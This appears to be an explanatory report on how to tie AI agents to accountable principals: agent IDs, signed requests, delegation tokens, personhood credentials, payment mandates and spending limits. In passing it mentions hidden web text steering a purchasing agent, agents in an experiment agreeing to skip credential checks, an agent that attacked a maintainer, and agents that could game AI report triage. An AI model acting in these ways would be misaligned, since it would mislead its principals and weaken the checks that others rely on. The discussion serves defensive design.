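Companies use HackerOne to invite outsiders to report security flaws in their products, often for a reward. The platform ranks the people who report flaws. In 2025 an AI system built by the company XBOW reached first place in the United States ranking, ahead of thousands of human researchers. By August it was first worldwide, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) by Waisman, who was XBOW's head of security.

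The ranking led people to believe, largely correctly, that the system could find real flaws. Before submitting a report, XBOW ran an automatic check that did not rely on a language model's opinion. According to XBOW, if a flaw would let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, for example, the system opened the page in its own browser and confirmed that the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on the system, warned against trusting language models "when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. The companies that received the reports then checked them again.

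According to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*, these companies had fixed 132 flaws and acknowledged another 303 out of more than 1,000 reports from XBOW. They had accepted fewer than half at that point, though some of the other reports may still have been awaiting a decision. These figures don't support XBOW's statement that the companies confirmed every submission. XBOW's staff had also reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. The record therefore reflects the work of both the staff and the system, and the system might not achieve the same results without the staff.

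Despite these reservations, this record is much better evidence than karma or stars. Each report made a specific claim that the recipient could test, and the recipient had good reason to reject false ones, since accepting one could mean paying a reward and wasting engineers' time. The recipients would also have been hard to invent, because many were well-known companies. By contrast, people can star a project without making any claim about it or checking it, and they lose nothing if it is worthless.

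The ranking counts the flaws XBOW found but not the ones it missed. Missed flaws matter most to a company that pays for a test before releasing a product, and XBOW turned to selling such tests after reaching first place. Skill at finding flaws also doesn't show that whoever controls the system would never exploit one, though a company trading under its own name has a lot to lose by doing so.

The invoice agent could build a similar record. If it reported 500 duplicate payments and independent clients confirmed 480 of them against their bank statements, the firm would learn more than it does from 300 five-star ratings. To find out how many duplicates the agent misses, the firm would need to test it on invoices with known duplicates.

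Checking every claim is becoming expensive as agents make more of them. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An AI system now assesses each report first, for about $2. On 764 past reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with human engineers 85% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about 200 of the 1,390 reports. If companies let such systems make the final decision, agents could climb the rankings by learning what the systems accept, and a high rank would no longer show that a person had confirmed the flaws.

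## Proposals to tie an agent to someone accountable

XBOW operated under its own name, but the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer used an account that its operator could abandon. Several groups want agents to carry evidence of who is responsible for them, so that people can tell such cases apart. Vendors often call the idea "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. The proposals variously certify which agent is acting, who sent a request, what the agent is permitted to do, or that a real person is behind it.

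### An ID for every agent

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up its maintenance and incident history. The company that runs the agent would create an ID for each instance, which is roughly one session with one user. One part of the ID would identify the system, such as a particular version of GPT-4, and the other would identify the instance. The ID would link to a description of the system, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it. The agent would send the ID with every request.

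Someone who receives an ID has to establish four things:

1. nobody changed it on the way;
2. its claimed author really wrote it;
3. it belongs to the agent that sent it;
4. the author is trustworthy.

An encrypted connection handles the first, and a digital signature handles the second. For the third, the company can bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's outputs, so that an impostor can't attach a copied ID to its own messages. Chan and colleagues don't resolve the fourth, or how to tell whether the information in the ID is accurate. They note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system description.

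Links between IDs would help investigators. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates several sub-agents that make the calls. If the phone company records an ID with each call, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But the user could break the chain by pasting the first agent's instructions into a new session.

An incident history would be of limited use to the firm with the invoices. If the agent opens a new session for the firm's job, the new instance has no history, so the firm would need incidents linked to the same system or the same user. Chan and colleagues allow for both. The firm would also need to know how many jobs the history covers, since two incidents in 40 jobs is a rate of 5% and two in 40,000 is 0.005%.

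*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two purposes an ID could serve. "Identity binding" links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. Certification attests to the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data.

Certification has a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others, possibly because the sites that most needed to reassure visitors were the most eager to get a certificate. Careless certifiers of agents could attract the worst operators in the same way.

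### Who sent the request

Any program can put a well-known agent's name on its requests. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), adds a signature that is much harder to copy. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one on its own web domain and keeps the other secret. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the receiving site's address and an expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature against it. If they match, somebody with the operator's secret key recently sent this request to this site.

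The signature identifies the operator, whose thousands of agents may all use the same key. It does not show which user an agent is working for or whether its model has recently changed. *HDP* (2026) reports that only one of the 30 agent systems in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests.

Name services would add a public directory of agents. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026), Jared Sine promotes the Agent Name Service, which builds on the system that matches website names to servers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells website names and helped develop the service, so the article is partly advocacy. Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps the agent's name and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. According to Sine, the service lets customers check who operates an agent, whether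 its software matches the registered version, and whether its software or owner has changed.

That would address a weakness in agents' records, but the article gives no test results. A registry of software versions could still fail to record a change in a rented model or the sale of the operator's whole business.

### What the agent may do

A person can already let a calendar app read their airline bookings without giving the app their airline password. The standard behind this is OAuth. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend it to agents in four steps:

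1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as the service behind a "sign in with Google" button.
2. The user registers the agent there, which produces a token describing the agent and its limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the user's identity token and the agent's token, and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which verifies them and checks that the permission covers the request.

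The agent's permission is temporary, and the user can cancel it early. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes this permission from ownership, which ties the agent to the person responsible for it. An owner should still be responsible for a theft by the agent even if the agent's permission has expired.

South and colleagues advise against relying on a language model to enforce limits written in ordinary language. An instruction to stay away from "sensitive data" leaves the agent to decide what is sensitive, whereas ordinary software can enforce a list of folders the agent may open, even if someone has tricked the agent. Such rules are tedious to write, so a model could draft them from the user's instructions for the user to approve.

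Some evidence suggests that agents should not be in charge of these checks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the check.

Permissions become harder to check when agents delegate to other agents. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to give consent and one app then deals with one service. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that if agent A delegates to B and B to C, no standard ready for everyday use lets every service trace C's authority back to the person. Operators may instead give agents a copy of the user's token or a key with very broad access, but both make it difficult to tell afterwards who did what.

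*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to check the whole delegation chain and forbid agents from passing on more authority than they have. An agent with permission to spend $600 could therefore give a sub-agent a limit of $200 but not $700. That rule alone would not stop the agent from giving four sub-agents $200 each, so somebody also has to keep track of the total.

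### A real person behind the agent

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office that checks tax numbers, gives each person at most one credential. When the person joins a marketplace, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a valid credential. The marketplace sees only a pseudonym, but it can tell if someone has already used the same credential to open an account there.

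On a different marketplace the person would have a different pseudonym. Neither the marketplaces nor the issuer could connect the two pseudonyms, even if they shared their data. This is close to the system Friedman and Resnick wanted, in which an intermediary gives each person one special name per market.

People could also use the credential to vouch for their agents. A marketplace would then learn that 300 agents belong to the same person, but not who that person is. If one of the agents did harm and the person failed to deal with it, the marketplace could temporarily stop them from vouching for any agents. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this would not help a victim who wanted to sue, because the credential does not identify the person.

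Counting people also avoids the difficult question of what counts as one agent. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that a "unique" agent would have to be defined by its model, operator and declared capabilities. By that definition, a thousand copies might be one agent, and a trivial change to one copy might make that copy a second agent.

### One purchase from start to finish

Online shopping uses several of these checks together. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes some of the schemes now available. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify agents, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission in signed "mandates", and OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for the checkout.

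Suppose a dental practice asks its agent to buy a printer by Friday for no more than $600. A purchase that combined these methods could work like this:

1. The practice signs a mandate for one printer, up to $600, valid until Friday.
2. The agent finds a printer for $540 and sends the shop a signed request. The shop checks the signature against the operator's published key.
3. The agent presents the mandate together with a hash of the order. If anyone alters the price or the delivery address, the hash no longer matches.
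4. The shop checks that the order is within the mandate's limits, and that nobody has cancelled the mandate or used it already.
5. The shop applies its own rules. It might ask the practice to confirm any first order above $500.
6. The shop takes the payment and sends the practice a signed receipt, which the practice can use to dispute the order.

The fourth step can fail if the agent, or someone who has copied the mandate, orders from two shops at the same time. Each shop sees an unused mandate, and the practice pays $1,080. *Provable Authority* proposes preventing this by reserving the money against a central record of the practice's limits before any sale goes ahead. It also describes work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to Google's protocol.

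After all six steps, the shop still doesn't know whether the agent chose the right printer. The practice may have needed one that prints labels, or hidden text on a web page may have steered the agent to this model. The shop also doesn't know how many of the agent's earlier purchases were returned. That may not matter much to the shop, because if one order in ten comes back and each return costs $40, the average cost is $4 on a $540 sale.

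The firm with the invoices is in a different position because it would be buying the agent's work. It most needs to know how good that work is, and a valid signature, mandate and receipt are no evidence of that.

### Which premises the proposals repair

| Premise | Agent ID with incident history | Signed requests and name services | Delegation credential | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
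| Past conduct predicts future conduct | Partly: adds incidents from other services | No | No | No |
| The same agent earned the record | Partly: the system's ID should change with the model | Partly: same operator, and perhaps the same registered software | No | No |
| The holder did not buy the record | No | Partly: a name service might report a sale | Partly: shows whose authority the agent has now | Partly: a new owner would have a different pseudonym |
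| The record reflects independent parties | Partly: links sub-agents to their creator | Partly: groups agents by operator | Partly: groups agents by principal | Mostly: limits each person's accounts |
| The holder has more to lose than to gain | Partly: incidents can follow the user | Partly: customers know whom to blame | Partly: caps spending and shows who authorised it | Partly: a ban follows the person |
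| Customers can read the record | Partly: puts it in a standard form | No | No | No |

Linking agents to a principal helps most with fake raters and whitewashing. If the invoice agent's 300 ratings came from 300 accounts with the same principal, a marketplace could count them as one opinion, or ignore them if that principal also owned the agent. An operator banned for theft could not simply return under a new name.

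Tying an agent to someone accountable does not show whether the agent is any good. A well-known company can still change its agent's configuration overnight. It can also run the same agent honestly for years without realising that the agent misses one duplicate payment in five. Knowing the principal's name isn't enough even for deterrence, since a company with few assets has little to lose unless it has also posted a stake.

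### Standards and governments in late 2026

There is no agreed standard yet. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals, both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now part of the material for work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is also drafting an "AI Identity Management System". The overlap may be smaller elsewhere. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared AI work at two of the main internet standards bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect.

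Engineers are still discussing what an agent's identifier should refer to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan reports that participants at a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco examined whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. This matters for reputation because a rating might describe every copy of an agent or only the copy that did the job.

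*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for views on how organisations should identify and control agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference talk on NIST's next steps. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) The concept paper mainly covers agents inside an organisation's own systems, where an employer can decide which ones to admit.

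US intelligence agencies want agents to have identities for a similar reason. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports an August speech by Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer. Cossa said that security policy used to give every user and device as little access as possible, but that agents now get everything they need to work independently. He said this would be safe only with "a common identity system", which the government did not yet have. His office planned to begin pilots in the fall. The article compares the idea to a digital birth certificate, a phrase that seems to be PYMNTS's own. An identity that records where an agent came from would help an agency decide what the agent may access, but it would not record the agent's work.

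*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. It notes that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so any rules have to come from many separate bodies.

Identity companies are moving faster. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announces a new name for a "Know Your Agent" framework and reports growing international demand for it. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026), published in the biometrics trade press, reports that several identity organisations are building ways to verify agents and have people approve their actions. These organisations stand to gain if agents need credentials, so their announcements are better evidence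 of what they are building than of whether customers need it.

### Privacy and exclusion

An agent's requests can reveal much more about a person than their browsing does. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs very little of this information, but if an identifier links the travel agent to the same person's shopping and health agents, somebody could piece together the rest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to find the agents most worth hijacking.

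Accountability does not always require telling customers who the principal is. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify users in criminal investigations. Personhood credentials protect privacy better, but a marketplace that bans a dishonest principal can't warn other marketplaces, because the same person has a different pseudonym on each. Sharing one pseudonym across marketplaces would let them enforce a ban together, but it would also let them track every honest user from site to site. It seems reasonable to accept a pseudonym for a $20 job and insist on a named company for one that puts $200,000 at risk.

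Some honest people could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document. They suggest several kinds of issuer, including some that do not rely on government papers, and requiring credentials only for optional features so that the basic service stays open to everyone. They also hope personhood credentials might be easier to get than the official digital identities that 3.3 billion people lack.

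Keeping the credential optional may not protect people without one. Adler and colleagues expect that trustworthy principals will volunteer the credential and that customers will therefore become suspicious of any agent without it. That suspicion would be fair only if every honest principal could get a credential. A refugee who runs a good translation agent but can't get one would look the same to customers as a fraudster.

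When people run agents on their own computers, no company issues IDs for those agents. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests an automated service to issue them, like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. The paper also recommends that services remain open to agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much those agents can do.

### Borrowed credentials and powerful issuers

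A fraudster can pay real people to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI systems. If a marketplace accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, an operator who wants 300 fake raters needs at least 100 people. If each account costs $20 to borrow, the ratings cost $6,000, compared with 81 cents for the same number on Base. As with account fees, this cost would deter only small frauds.

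Issuers can make credentials harder to lend by regularly requiring holders to prove they still control them. Lenders also risk a ban if the borrower misbehaves, though this won't deter someone who never planned to use the marketplace. Stolen credentials are worse because an innocent person may get the blame. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

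Issuers would gain considerable power. They could refuse people, create false credentials for their own use, or come under pressure from a government that wants to silence its critics. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. But a marketplace has to weigh the risk of a few powerful issuers against the risk of more fake accounts, because each extra issuer gives every person another credential. If the marketplace accepted ten issuers instead of three, the operator could get 300 raters from 30 people instead of 100.

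### Agents whose principal nobody can find

Some agents will carry no credentials. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace them without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its records for the canary and finds the account responsible. A simple phrase is enough unless the owner is trying to hide. In that case, the investigator builds the canary into the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrasing and the agent can't filter it out without doing its task worse. In the paper's tests, simple canaries were almost always detectable when nobody tried to remove them, and canaries based on meaning withstood attempts to remove them.

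The method depends on the supplier's cooperation. It would not work for an agent that runs an open model on its owner's computer, because no supplier would have records to search. It also identifies the owner only after the agent has attracted an investigator's attention, so a customer who has already lost $200,000 may learn who the owner is without recovering the money.

An agent can also outlive its owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes a fictional standard under which every agent must have a human owner and pass to a human heir. Without a reliable test of who is human, an agent could name another agent or one of its own wallets as heir. Even with such a test, nobody may want to inherit the agent. Marketplaces could avoid some of these problems by requiring principals to renew their credentials and suspending any agent whose principal doesn't.

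### Limiting the action instead

In *Know Your Agent* (2026), Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argues that organisations should not count on agents to identify themselves. An agent working inside a customer's own browser sends the same cookies and device signals as the customer, so the organisation may not be able to tell that software is in control. Loosemore recommends checking an agent's credentials when it has them and, either way, applying safeguards to every important action, including spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly warns that knowing who is requesting access doesn't settle whether to grant it.

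In the earlier example, limiting how much an agent can take reduces the expected loss from theft more than identity checks do. The firm faced a 5.9% chance that an agent with a clean record was waiting to steal, so its expected loss on a $200,000 job was about $11,800. Identity checks that removed half of the thieves would reduce that to roughly $6,000. A $500 limit on what the agent could take would reduce it to about $30, even without identity checks.

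Limits also work against an attacker who has hijacked an honest company's agent, even though the agent's credentials would all be valid. But South and colleagues point out that people who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading them. A cap on each action can also fail if an agent acts many times, since 400 payments of $500 add up to $200,000. Someone has to limit the total for each principal, which requires knowing which agents belong to that principal.

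Limits also do not help when the harm comes from poor work. If the invoice agent cannot make payments but overlooks a $3,000 duplicate, the firm loses the money even though the agent never exceeded its permission. To recover it, the firm would need a contract that covers such mistakes and a principal it can find.
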